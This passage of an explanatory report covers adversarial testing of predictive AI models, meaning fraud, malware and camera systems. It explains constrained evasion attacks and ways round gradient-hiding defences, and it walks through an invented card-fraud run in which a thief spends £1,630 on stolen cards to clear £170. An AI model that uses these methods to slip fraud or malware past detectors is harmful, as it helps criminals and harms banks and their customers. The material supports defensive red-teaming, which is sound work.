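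CAPGD still fails under some constraints. It made no difference to any of the five models that detected botnets (networks of hijacked computers), where the traffic data had to satisfy 360 rules. For such cases, Simonetto and colleagues add MOEVA, a search that creates many altered records, keeps the most promising and combines them to make new ones. MOEVA is slower but needs no gradients, so it also works on decision trees. The combined attack, CAA, tries CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails.

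*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks. The table gives the range across five network designs with ordinary training. Accuracy is measured only on the cases an attacker would want to change, such as rejected loans or malicious links, and impossible records count as failed attacks.

| Task | Constraints | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
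|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 9 | 66–70% | 0–54% |
| Phishing links | 14 | 93–94% | 9–58% |
| Survival in intensive care | 31 | 72–80% | 5–61% |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 95–98% | 0–95% |
| Malware | 7 | 93–99% | 93–97% |

A model's accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. The five credit-scoring models were within about three percentage points of each other before the attack, but one kept most of its accuracy under attack while the other four fell below 8 per cent. For models with ordinary training, robustness to unconstrained attacks was also unrelated to robustness to attacks that had to respect the constraints.

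The high robust accuracy in the malware row may reflect the attack's limits more than the models' strength. The malware data has 24,222 fields, far more than any of the other datasets, and each constraint involves most of those fields. The botnet results show how misleading a failed search can be. One network's robust accuracy was still 94 per cent after MOEVA had run for 100 rounds. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the rounds, it fell below 40 per cent, and after 1,000 rounds it was zero, though two other designs withstood the attack even then.

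These searches also require far more queries than a card thief could make. At 100 new records per round, MOEVA makes 10,000 queries on a single record in 100 rounds, and 100,000 in 1,000 rounds. Testers can run that many on an isolated copy of the model. A successful search shows that a weakness exists, but the testers then have to determine whether anyone could find it in a few dozen attempts.

CAA and CAPGD remain in use. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used them to attack a newer type of model that developers train once and apply to many different tables. It excluded CaFA, which couldn't handle the number of constraints in the data. Zeng and colleagues used CAPGD for their white-box tests in 2026.

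A client's data still needs its own list of rules, which may be the hardest part to turn into a routine service. Even among public datasets, only five met the requirements for *TabularBench*, which included real data, clear definitions and known relationships between fields. A bank's data has hundreds of fields, and some of the rules may be known only to the engineers who built those fields. Testers will count impossible payments as successful attacks if they miss a rule, and will overlook real attacks if they invent one.

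When a thief has few options, trying them all may be better than using any of these methods. If the thief can choose from 10 amounts, 20 merchants and 6 times of day, there are 1,200 combinations for each payment, and a tester can try them all on a copy of the model in seconds. The result is exact for those options, and the tester doesn't need a gradient or a measure of distance.

### Files that must still work

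Malware detectors often turn a program into a list of numbers that records, for example, which functions it calls and how large its parts are. An attack like PGD can find a list that the detector would classify as harmless, but the attacker needs a program, and there may be no program that matches the list. The list might also describe software that never connects to the internet, which is useless to an attacker who wants to steal passwords and send them back over the network.

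*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the real objects the "problem space" and the lists of numbers the "feature space". It is easy to compute the list for a program but generally impossible to calculate a program from a list, so an attacker has to change the program, check the new list, and try again. Each change has side effects. Code added to make a program look more harmless brings in whatever it depends on, and some of those additions may make the program look more suspicious.

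Pierazzi and colleagues set out four questions that anyone designing such an attack should answer:

- Which changes can the attacker make? It may be safe to add to a program but not to remove anything.
- What has to stay the same? Malware must still do its harmful work.
- Would the result look plausible to an analyst who inspects it?
- Would the change survive ordinary processing, such as a tool that strips out unused code?

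No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so testers have to run both on trial inputs and compare their behavior. They have to do this on isolated machines because the files are real malware. If each check takes two minutes, 1,000 altered files will occupy one machine for 33 hours. A tester who skips the check may count broken files as successes.

Pierazzi and colleagues automated the work for one type of file, Android apps, and tested their system with 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. It evaded a well-known academic detector and a version of that detector hardened against attack, and took a few minutes per app on average. That is fast enough for a commercial service, but the system would be useful only to clients who need to test an Android malware detector. Adapting it to Windows programs or PDF files would mean repeating much of the engineering.

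### Cameras

An attacker whose target uses a camera usually has to change a physical object, such as a road sign or a pair of spectacles, and can't control how the camera will capture it. Small printed details disappear first. Suppose a pattern makes each printed dot 8 brightness levels lighter or darker at random, and each dot fills one pixel at five metres. At 20 metres, each pixel covers a block of 4 by 4 dots. The camera averages the 16 changes, which partly cancel out, so the typical change falls from 8 levels to 2.

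Angle and light weaken the pattern further. A flat sign seen from 60 degrees to one side appears half as wide, so the pattern's details look narrower than in the attacker's calculation. Dim light reduces contrast, and glare can wipe out part of the pattern. Printers also can't reproduce every colour on a screen. If a pattern worked at 80 per cent of distances, 70 per cent of angles and 60 per cent of light levels, and the three were independent, it would work in only about 34 per cent of combinations.

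To make a pattern keep working as the view changes, a tester can simulate many views of the object and follow the average gradient across them, instead of the gradient for one picture. This tends to produce large, bold shapes rather than fine speckles, so people notice the pattern more easily. That matters at a staffed border gate but hardly at all on an empty road.

How often the pattern has to work depends on the attacker's goal. An impostor at a gate that takes pictures for several seconds may need to fool it in only one frame, while someone hiding from a security camera has to fool it in nearly all of them. If a pattern works in 90 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of staying hidden for 30 frames is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the true chance is probably higher, but the success rate for single pictures is still the wrong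 figure to give the client.

A tester therefore has to print the pattern and photograph it with the client's own camera. Five distances, five angles and four kinds of light make 100 combinations for each object, and somebody has to set up each one. A digital attack is a useful first stage because it takes little effort, and a pattern that fails even in simulation is hardly worth printing. But a digital success rate is a poor predictor of how the camera would perform at the client's site.

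### A run against the card-fraud model

Suppose the invented bank supplies 200 declined payments instead of the 50 in its original scope, and keeps the limit of 500 total attempts. The testers first attack an isolated copy of the model with no constraints, then apply the conditions a thief would face.

| Condition | Payments that get through | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 180 | 90% |
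| A thief could really make the changes | 50 | 25% |
| The payment also passes the rules engine | 20 | 10% |
| The testers succeed within 500 attempts | 12 | 6% |

All four figures are correct, and a supplier could put any of them at the top of its report.

The 90 per cent figure matters mostly to the bank's data scientists. It means that modest changes to the inputs can reverse the model's decisions, but most of these changes are to things like the age of the account, which a thief with only a stolen card cannot change. They would matter if a dishonest employee could edit the bank's records, or if a fault in another system sent the model wrong values.

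The 25 per cent measures how vulnerable the model is to this thief, who can change only the amount, merchant and timing. If the bank wants to improve the model, it should study these 50 payments. If most of them got through because the thief waited until the next day, for example, the engineers could add an input that counts payments over a whole week.

The testers also need to explain how they arrived at the 50. If they took the 180 successes and discarded the impossible ones, 50 is a minimum, because the unconstrained attack may have changed an account's age when a different merchant would also have worked. Zeng and colleagues' loan results show how large the difference can be, so the testers should run the attack again with the constraints built in. If the rerun finds 90 payments, the later figures will probably rise too.

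The rules engine stopped 30 of the 50 payments, so the bank depends heavily on it and should ask which rules stopped them. If a single rule stopped 25, and a manager later relaxes it because customers complain, the number of payments getting through could rise from 20 to 45 without any change to the model.

The 6 per cent is the best estimate of what the thief described in the scope could achieve. The other eight payments are still vulnerable, but the testers ran out of attempts before getting them approved. A gang that can make 2,000 attempts might get most of them approved. The bank can make this harder by blocking cards sooner or by linking attempts from the same device.

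Even 6 per cent may be enough to make the attack profitable. Of the 500 attempts, 488 failed. At three declined payments per card and £10 per card, the thief would need 163 cards, costing £1,630. If each of the 12 successful payments buys goods worth £300, and the thief resells the goods at half price, the sales bring in £1,800, leaving a profit of £170. The bank or its customers lose £3,600.

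## Checking and reporting the results

In the invented bank's test, 188 of the 200 payments stayed blocked. Before reporting that number, the testers need to find out whether the model resisted the attack or the attack didn't work properly. They may have chosen poor settings or made a programming mistake, or a defence may have blocked their search method without removing the weakness.

### How attacks go wrong

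In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues retested published defences whose original tests had overstated their strength. They diagnosed and fixed the problems in each attack, then reran it on 100 images.

| Defence | Fault in the original attack | Robust accuracy at first | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks that vote | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
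| Training that makes outputs extreme (distillation) | Computed slopes were zero | 95% | 1% |
| Random changes to every input | Slopes varied from run to run | 32% | 0% |
| JPEG compression of every input | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Detector for attacked images | Slopes were tiny and steps too few | 77% | 1% |

The distillation result comes from rounding. Many models turn a raw score *s* into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), whose slope is *p*(1 − *p*). At *s* = 20, *p* is 0.999999998, which a computer that keeps about seven digits stores as exactly 1. The computed slope is then 1 × 0 = 0, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The model is no safer, and the tester can avoid the problem by attacking *s* instead of *p*.

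In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partially. If a defence rounds or compresses the input, the tester can run that step normally but calculate the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. If a defence adds randomness, the tester can average the gradient over many runs. Commercial testers will meet hidden gradients even where nobody intended a defence, because ordinary decision trees and rounded inputs also hide them.

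Programming errors are also common. Pintor and colleagues found that the version of PGD in each of the four most-used Python libraries returned the last altered input it had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes Sabre, a defence that a leading security conference had accepted. Correcting one line of its test code cut Sabre's robust accuracy to zero. Sabre's developers changed the defence three times, and Carlini broke each new version with a similarly small edit, the last time by adding a minus sign.

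Even testers who try to adapt their attack often don't adapt it enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) covers the 13 defences mentioned earlier. Nearly all of their developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused one built for a different defence.

Software can do some of the tuning in an adaptive attack, but a person still has to think of techniques that the software lacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches through combinations of known techniques. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3 and 51 per cent more adversarial examples than the leading automatic attack, and it did about as well or better on the rest. These results suggest that Tramèr and colleagues go too far in concluding that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

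This work takes time that a client may not expect to pay for. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. A client can avoid much of that cost by supplying a working copy of its system.

### Checks before believing a failure

Testers can catch many of these errors with a few standard checks, most of which come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

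| Check | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Success rate stays the same | If it rises, the search stopped too early. If it falls, the code may be discarding successes |
| Allow larger changes | Success rate rises or levels off | The search is faulty or badly tuned |
| Allow unlimited changes | Success rate reaches nearly 100% | The attack is broken, or something hides the gradients |
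| Compare with a black-box attack | The white-box attack does at least as well | Something hides the gradients |
| Try many random changes | They find nothing that the main attack missed | The main search is getting stuck |
| Attack a model with a known weakness | The attack succeeds | The attack code is wrong |
| Adapt the attack to the defence | Success rate stays the same | If it rises, the defence had only blocked the standard attack |

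The testers should remove every constraint on the attacker for the check with unlimited changes. A thief who can't alter an account's age may have no way to get some payments approved, so the testers shouldn't expect 100 per cent success with that constraint in place. Without constraints, they can replace all the details of a blocked payment with those of an approved one. If their software still can't get the payment approved, the software is at fault.

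Pintor and colleagues ran a similar check on six well-regarded image models. For each model, the attack failed on at least 2 of 10 images, even with no limit on how much it could change them. The published robustness figures for these models may therefore be too high.

An attack can pass every check and still miss a weakness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would satisfy its whole checklist. Athalye and colleagues explain that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to rule out all of them.

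### The same attack in different software

A tester who downloads a well-known attack may get a weak version of it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They ran the attacks on nine image models, mostly with default settings.

AttackBench limited each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting passes that compute an output and passes that compute a gradient. A limit on steps would have been less fair, because some attacks need several passes per step. AttackBench also kept the best altered image from each run, so ending on a worse one didn't lower an attack's score.

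To score the attacks, Cinà and colleagues recorded the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. This gave a best-known curve of how robust accuracy falls as the allowed change grows. An attack's "optimality" measures how close its own curve comes to that one:

optimality = (*R* − area under the attack's curve) / (*R* − area under the best-known curve)

Here *R* is the area under the curve if accuracy never fell. Suppose a model is 90 per cent accurate and the best-known curve falls in a straight line to zero at a change of 8 brightness levels. Then *R* is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the area under the best-known curve is 3.6. If a weaker attack's curve falls only to 45 per cent, also in a straight line, the area under it is 5.4, so its optimality is (7.2 − 5.4) / (7.2 − 3.6) = 50 per cent. A tester who used the weaker attack would report 45 per cent robust accuracy at a change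 of 8 levels, when the true figure is zero.

Small details caused the largest differences. On the CIFAR10 photographs, under one measure of distance, the inventors' code for the APGD attack scored 90.9 per cent, while the version in ART, IBM's open-source collection, scored 26 per cent. If the curves were straight lines, these scores would correspond to reported robust accuracies of 8 and 67 per cent on the hypothetical model above. ART's version started from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller changes. A tester who noticed this could change the setting or allow more passes.

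The inventors' code isn't always the best choice either. On ImageNet, under a different measure of distance, it scored 39.1 per cent, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97 per cent. The two versions used different loss functions by default.

These results matter to buyers because commercial and industrial tools use the same libraries. The Knogin product described earlier connects to ART. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a tool from the French research programme Confiance.ai that also connects to it. A buyer should ask which attacks a supplier ran, which library and version they came from, and what settings were used. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, also advise users to audit attack code before relying on it. Combining several attacks is worthwhile too, because none scored 100 per cent on AttackBench. However, the benchmark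 covers only image models and gradient-based attacks, so a bank can't use it to choose an attack for a fraud model.

### Is evaluation getting harder?

Nicholas Carlini, who worked on several of these studies, also co-wrote a 2025 position paper with Rando and colleagues. They argue that problems in adversarial machine learning have become harder to define, solve and evaluate as researchers have moved from classifiers to language models. With a classifier, an automatic attack can follow the gradient towards a wrong label, and such attacks consistently outperform human attackers. With language models, people still find the best attacks by hand. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers often can't repeat a result.

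Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the field looks less successful only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough, even if no single safeguard is reliable. They answer that complicated, secret safeguards are hard for outsiders to test rigorously, so nobody can be sure how well they work.

Rando and colleagues say that the basic problem of tiny changes to images that fool a model remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. A bank's fraud system is also hard to test for some of the same reasons as a chatbot. There is no agreed limit on what an attacker may change, the system combines several parts, and the bank may retrain it during the test. The client should freeze one version for the testers, or at least tell them when it changes.

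### How much could be chance?

Testers try an attack on a sample of inputs, so the success rate partly depends on which inputs they happened to pick. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 60 of 400 randomly chosen payments, or 15 per cent. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way. The Wilson method, which makes a small correction because rates can't fall below zero, gives an interval of about 12 to 19 per cent. If the 400 payments include many near-copies from the same gang, they carry less information than 400 unrelated ones, and the true interval is wider.

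If an attack fails in all 300 attempts on different payments, its true success rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If a bank blocks 10,000 fraudulent payments a month, a 1 per cent success rate would mean that an attacker could get 100 of them through.

Sampling error matters most when a client wants to know whether a fix worked. Suppose the attack succeeds on 60 of 400 payments before the fix and on 44 of a new sample of 400 afterwards. The success rate has fallen from 15 to 11 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a fall of nearly 9 points to a rise of nearly 1. If the fix did nothing, a gap of at least 4 points in either direction would still appear about 9 per cent of the time. The testers would need about 1,100 payments in each sample to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting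 a real fall of this size.

Using the same 400 payments both times often helps, because the testers can then ignore the payments whose result stayed the same and compare how many the fix protected with how many became vulnerable.

| What happened to the 400 payments | Protected | Newly vulnerable | Chance of a gap this large if the fix made no difference overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few results changed | 20 | 4 | 0.2% |
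| Many results changed | 58 | 42 | 13% |

In both rows, the number of successful attacks falls from 60 to 44. The drop in the first row is strong evidence of an improvement, while the drop in the second could easily be chance. Reusing inputs also has a drawback, because if the client's engineers have seen the 400 payments, they may have fixed the model only for those. The testers should therefore keep the payments secret or add a fresh sample.

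A client can also decide in advance what counts as a pass. The Confiance.ai process requires engineers to state the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour before testing, which prevents arguments afterwards. If a bank will accept a success rate of at most 10 per cent, it should require the top of the interval to be below 10 per cent, not just the measured rate. With 400 payments, this allows at most 28 successes, or 7 per cent.

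These intervals don't account for attacks that the testers didn't try. The voting networks in the first table scored 48 per cent on 100 images under a 10-step attack, with a 95 per cent interval of about 38 to 58 per cent. Testing more images with that attack would only have narrowed the interval, but the networks scored zero when the attack ran for 100 steps.

### What to put in the report

Another tester should be able to repeat every finding. The report should include the exact version of the model, its threshold and preprocessing, the attack code and all its settings, the random seeds, and each payment before and after the attack. It should also describe the attempts that failed. Tramèr and colleagues observe that researchers usually publish only the final, successful attack, so readers learn little about how to find the next one.

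Testers who run several attacks should count an input as vulnerable if any attack succeeds. Suppose one attack works on 30 of 400 payments and another works on a different 30. Each has a success rate of 7.5 per cent, but a thief who can use both succeeds on 15 per cent.

Managers also need to know what the attack would cost both the criminal and the bank. In the invented bank's test, a thief who spent £1,630 on stolen cards would make a profit of £170, while the bank or its customers would lose £3,600. If someone repeated this every week, the losses would reach about £187,000 a year. The report should include how long the testers worked on the attack, because a thief who needs a month to develop it may not bother for £170 a week.

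Clients often want a single severity score too. Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is based on how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much it harms a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS suits a fraud model poorly. Under version 3.1, an attack that anyone can carry out over the internet and that damages only integrity scores 7.5 if the tester judges the attack easy and the damage high, but 3.7 if the tester judges the attack difficult and the damage low. Reasonable testers could disagree on both points, and neither score reflects the 6 per cent success rate or the £1,630.

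*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) notes that CVSS also has no good way to describe an attack that only makes a model's decisions worse. *Towards an Improved Understanding of Software Vulnerability Assessment Using Data-Driven Approaches* (2022) adds that a fixed score may soon be out of date if the model is retrained, because updates will probably change which inputs fool it.

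Researchers have proposed alternatives, but the field hasn't agreed on one. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) built a score for attacks on machine learning by asking security experts to compare the attacks' characteristics in pairs. *CORTEX* (2025) proposed another scoring system for AI risks. Until there is an agreed scale, testers can rate findings on whatever scale the client uses for other fraud or security risks and show the figures behind each rating. A bank, for example, can then compare them with its other problems.

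### Why there is rarely a clean patch

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the harm. For an ordinary software bug, a programmer can often find the faulty line and correct it. A trained model has no such line because its decisions come from all of its weights together, and changing the weights to block one attack also changes its decisions on other inputs.

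The three-input fraud model, which blocks payments that score 2 or more, shows the difficulty of fixing a weakness. A thief who waited until the next day got £500 from a one-year-old account with a score of 1.5. The engineers could raise the weight on the amount from 0.4 to 0.5, which would lift the score to 2 and block the payment. But the thief could then ask for £490, which would score 1.95 and go through. The change would also block an honest customer's single £600 purchase from a two-year-old account, because its score would rise from 1.4 to 2.

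Replacing the model may not help either. Spring and colleagues compare weaknesses in learning algorithms to weaknesses in an encryption method, which affect every program that uses the method. A new model that the bank trains in the same way on the same data will probably have similar weaknesses.

### Choosing a remedy

Most remedies are therefore mitigations. The client can choose among several, besides the cheaper controls discussed earlier.

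| Remedy | What it works against | Main cost | How an attacker may get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on attacked inputs | Attacks similar to those used in training | Much more computation, usually lower accuracy | Use a different kind of change |
| Input checks | Impossible or unusual inputs | Rejects some honest inputs | Make the input look ordinary |
| Query limits | Attacks that need many attempts | Inconveniences some honest users | Spread the attempts out, or practise on a substitute model |
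| Human review | Inputs that look wrong to an expert | Staff time and delays | Change only what reviewers don't see |

Retraining on attacked inputs has the best record of the four in research on images. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, a model trained this way kept 48 per cent accuracy under attack, while an ordinary one fell to zero. Athalye and colleagues found that this method didn't depend on hidden gradients, but noted that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. A bank should therefore train on changes that thieves can make, such as a different merchant or time of day, rather than on small changes to every field.

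Input checks raise few false alarms when they enforce a firm rule, such as rejecting a loan application whose monthly instalment doesn't match the amount. Checks that look for merely suspicious inputs raise more. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month, 1,000 of them attacks, and a check catches 80 per cent of the attacks but also flags 1 per cent of honest payments. It will flag 800 attacks and about 10,000 honest payments, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms will be correct. Such checks can also do badly once an attacker takes them into account, as the compression and detector rows in the first table show.

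Query limits may be the best value for the invented bank. If it blocked cards after two declined payments instead of three, the thief would need 244 cards, costing £2,440, to make the same 488 failed attempts. The stolen goods would still sell for £1,800, so the thief would lose £640. Some honest customers would have their cards blocked after two mistaken declines, and the bank can estimate how many from its records. The limit would be less effective against a thief who develops the attack on a substitute model and needs only a few attempts on the real one.

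Human review is flexible but expensive. Reviewing 500 payments a day at five minutes each takes about 42 hours of work, or six people working seven-hour days. Human review makes more sense for large payments, where preventing one fraud can pay for many reviews.

Combining remedies doesn't always help. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences, when combined with training on attacked inputs, did worse than that training alone. The testers should measure the remedies separately and then together.

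### What to retest

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends checking that each fix works and doesn't cause new problems. For a retrained model, checking for new problems is as important as checking the fix. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a newer image model can be more robust on average and still fail on inputs where its predecessor had resisted attack. The paper also presents a training method that penalises such reversals. The method reduced them in the paper's experiments, which used only images.

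The quickest retest is to submit the old attacked payments again. The fix has failed if the new model approves them, but the testers learn little if it blocks them, because a slightly different change may still work. They should run the attack again from the original payments, including those it failed on before, and adapt it to whatever the client has added. They should then try a fresh sample of payments.

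The client should also measure accuracy on ordinary payments, since a model that blocks everything would pass every attack test. If retraining has shifted the scores, the old threshold may now block too many legitimate payments or let too much fraud through, and the rules engine may catch different payments. The retest should therefore cover the whole system in the original scope.

A bank that retrains its model every month can't hire outside testers each time, but its own staff can replay the saved attacks and rerun the automatic ones after each update. It should bring the testers back when it adds inputs, changes the type of model or relaxes a rule that had been stopping attacks.

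## Repeating the work: toolkits, standing teams and AI agents

A bank's staff can replay a saved attack on next month's version of the same fraud model, but a testing firm has to repeat its work on different clients' models, such as another bank's and then an insurer's. It therefore needs attack code that still runs, a way to connect that code to each client's system, records of earlier runs, staff who can use all of these, and a way to add new attacks as researchers publish them.

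The hardest part is often connecting the attack program to the system being tested. The program works on lists of numbers, while a bank's system works on payments, so someone has to write an adapter between them. For the three-input fraud model, a crude adapter would let the program change every input directly, including the age of the account. A better adapter lets it vary only what a thief controls, such as how much to spend and how long to wait, and calculates the inputs from those choices.

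| Thief's choice | Amount (£100s), payments that day, account age | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 today | 5, 3, 1 | 3.3 | Blocked |
| £300 today | 3, 3, 1 | 2.5 | Blocked |
| £600 tomorrow | 6, 0, 1 | 1.9 | Approved |
| £700 tomorrow | 7, 0, 1 | 2.3 | Blocked |

An ordinary black-box attack can search these choices without built-in knowledge of fraud, because the adapter supplies that knowledge. Another bank's inputs would need a new adapter, but a firm that tests only card-fraud models could reuse much of the old one, since every card payment has an amount, a merchant and a time.

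### Open-source toolkits

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source collection that IBM started, supplies code for evasion, poisoning, model extraction and membership inference attacks. The tester wraps the client's model in a standard interface that returns the model's outputs and, if the tester has the weights, its gradients. After that, switching from one attack to another, such as from PGD to HopSkipJump, takes a few lines of code. For a black-box model, the tester writes a function that submits inputs and returns the model's outputs.

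Some of ART's attacks let the tester hold chosen inputs fixed, but the tester has to know which ones to fix. A mistake in a shared library can also affect the tests for every client. In the comparison by Cinà and colleagues described earlier, ART's version of the APGD attack did far worse than the code written by the attack's inventors, largely because of a default setting.

Counterfit, which Microsoft released in 2021, is a layer on top of such libraries. The tester describes the target once and runs attacks on it with typed commands. Counterfit handles images, text, audio and tables, with gradient-based and black-box attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues object that testers must still understand the types of attack, tune them for each kind of data and assemble the workflow by hand, which makes it too difficult for non-specialists who want a routine check. Dheekonda helped build Counterfit,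 so the criticism is informed, but it also favours the alternative that Dreadnode sells.

In May 2026 Dheekonda and colleagues still listed both tools among the main frameworks for attacking traditional models, and Knogin was advertising its connection to ART. This suggests continued interest, but people can go on using software long after its developers stop fixing it. Before relying on either tool, a tester should check when it was last released and whether anyone answers bug reports, then run an attack on a model with a known weakness, using current versions of the software the tool depends on. An abandoned toolkit may keep working on a machine that has the old versions of that software, but it won't gain new attacks. To use the constrained attacks that researchers published in 2024 for tabular data, a tester may have to add them from the researchers' own code.

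The US military's research agency, DARPA, considers the existing tools inadequate for its purposes. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to possible contractors, lists four gaps: tools, tested procedures, places to practise and guidelines for certifying teams. The slide listing these gaps includes pictures credited to the websites of Counterfit and ART.

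### DARPA's standing team

SABER is DARPA's attempt to fill those gaps by building an AI red team as a model for others. DARPA's *SABER* says that there is "still a limited ability" to assess deployed military AI for adversarial weaknesses, and that nobody has demonstrated the attacks from the research literature in operational settings. Bastian, who manages the programme, goes further and says operational AI red teaming does not exist. Outsiders can't check this, because any such work would probably be secret.

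DARPA worries that laboratory results may not carry over to the field. Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. An enemy might have neither, but might be able to combine an attack on the model with hacking or jamming.

The programme targets discriminative (predictive) models and excludes generative ones. In *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was working on red teaming for generative AI but was "not focused on classic machine learning", which matches what suppliers advertise.

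Three groups take part in DARPA's SABER programme. Contractors develop attack techniques, which one of them combines into a single toolkit. Other organisations provide existing military vehicles as targets. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks with the contractors' help. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that a company specialising only in hacking could compete, because DARPA would bring the specialists together itself. Few commercial testing firms could assemble such a team for one client.

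DARPA's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), permits a wide range of attacks. A contractor might print adversarial patterns on glare-resistant material, corrupt a sensor's signal, or break into the database that engineers use to retrain a model. Contractors may hack the vehicle to steal a model's weights, but they may not take over the steering without touching the AI, because that would be an ordinary cyberattack.

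There are two nine-month exercises. In the first, the team tries to slow down a self-driving vehicle on rough terrain. In the second, it tries to stop drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise includes four field experiments of at least seven days, in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses existing techniques to set a baseline, and the team starts using the contractors' new tools in the second. Attacking the same kind of target four times lets the team find out why an attack failed, rebuild it and try again, whereas a commercial client who pays for one engagement and a retest gets only two attempts.

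The ground vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The team has to consider how an attack affects several of these sensors at once. A printed pattern that makes a boulder look like grass to a camera may be useless if the lidar still detects something solid.

The solicitation ruled out giving the team passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model weights before an attack. But in the later FAQ, DARPA said it would try white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. It didn't define "hidden-box", but used the term in reply to a question about "no box" access, in which an attacker can't query the model. If DARPA runs similar attacks at all four levels and publishes the results, commercial clients would have their first measurement of how much each kind of access helps an attack on a working system.

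### Scoring the red team

DARPA measures the red team's own performance, with the formula

*R* = 1 / (θ*ₚP* + θ*ₜT* + θ*꜀C*).

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* is the time the team needs to create and deliver the attack, and *C* is the cost, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The three θs are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each term matters in that exercise. A team raises *R* by doing more damage, working faster or spending less. The targets in each exercise are increases over the baseline of 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

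Suppose the baseline attack slows a vehicle to 80 per cent of its normal speed, *T* and *C* are both 0.5, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost.

| Case | *P* | *T* | *C* | *R* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.54 | – |
| More damage | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.15 | +40% |
| Same damage, faster and cheaper | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2.15 | +40% |
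| No attack | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | +30% |

The third row matters most for a testing service. The team reaches the final target by cutting the time and cost of the same attack by about three quarters, without slowing the vehicle any further. Academic papers usually report only how well an attack works, so researchers get little credit for making it easy to repeat.

As the last row shows, a team could beat the formula's 20 per cent target by doing nothing, because doing nothing is quick and free. DARPA could prevent this by setting a minimum level of damage or giving *P* more weight. Bastian's slides include a diagram of a "feasible region" for the three terms, which may serve this purpose, but the slides don't define the region. They also calculate *P* by dividing the drones' failure rate by their success rate, which would make *P* rise as the attack improved. The solicitation avoids this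 problem by using the same measure of performance with and without the attack.

*R* can't be used to compare red teams unless they use the same weights, scaling and target. A 40 per cent increase is also weak evidence that a team is good if its baseline was poor. A commercial firm would find it simpler to track the three terms separately: the damage its attacks do, the days they take and what they cost.

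### Contracts and results

DARPA has announced at least three awards, totaling about $12.6 million. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported awards of $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million to BAE Systems, both in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a company that develops research software, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

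HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) records 51 bids in the competition that Lockheed won. This is consistent with the claim that few firms can attack predictive models, because the bidders were asking for money to develop techniques, whereas a bank needs a supplier that already has a working method. Some bidders may also have offered only one part of an attack, such as printing or hacking.

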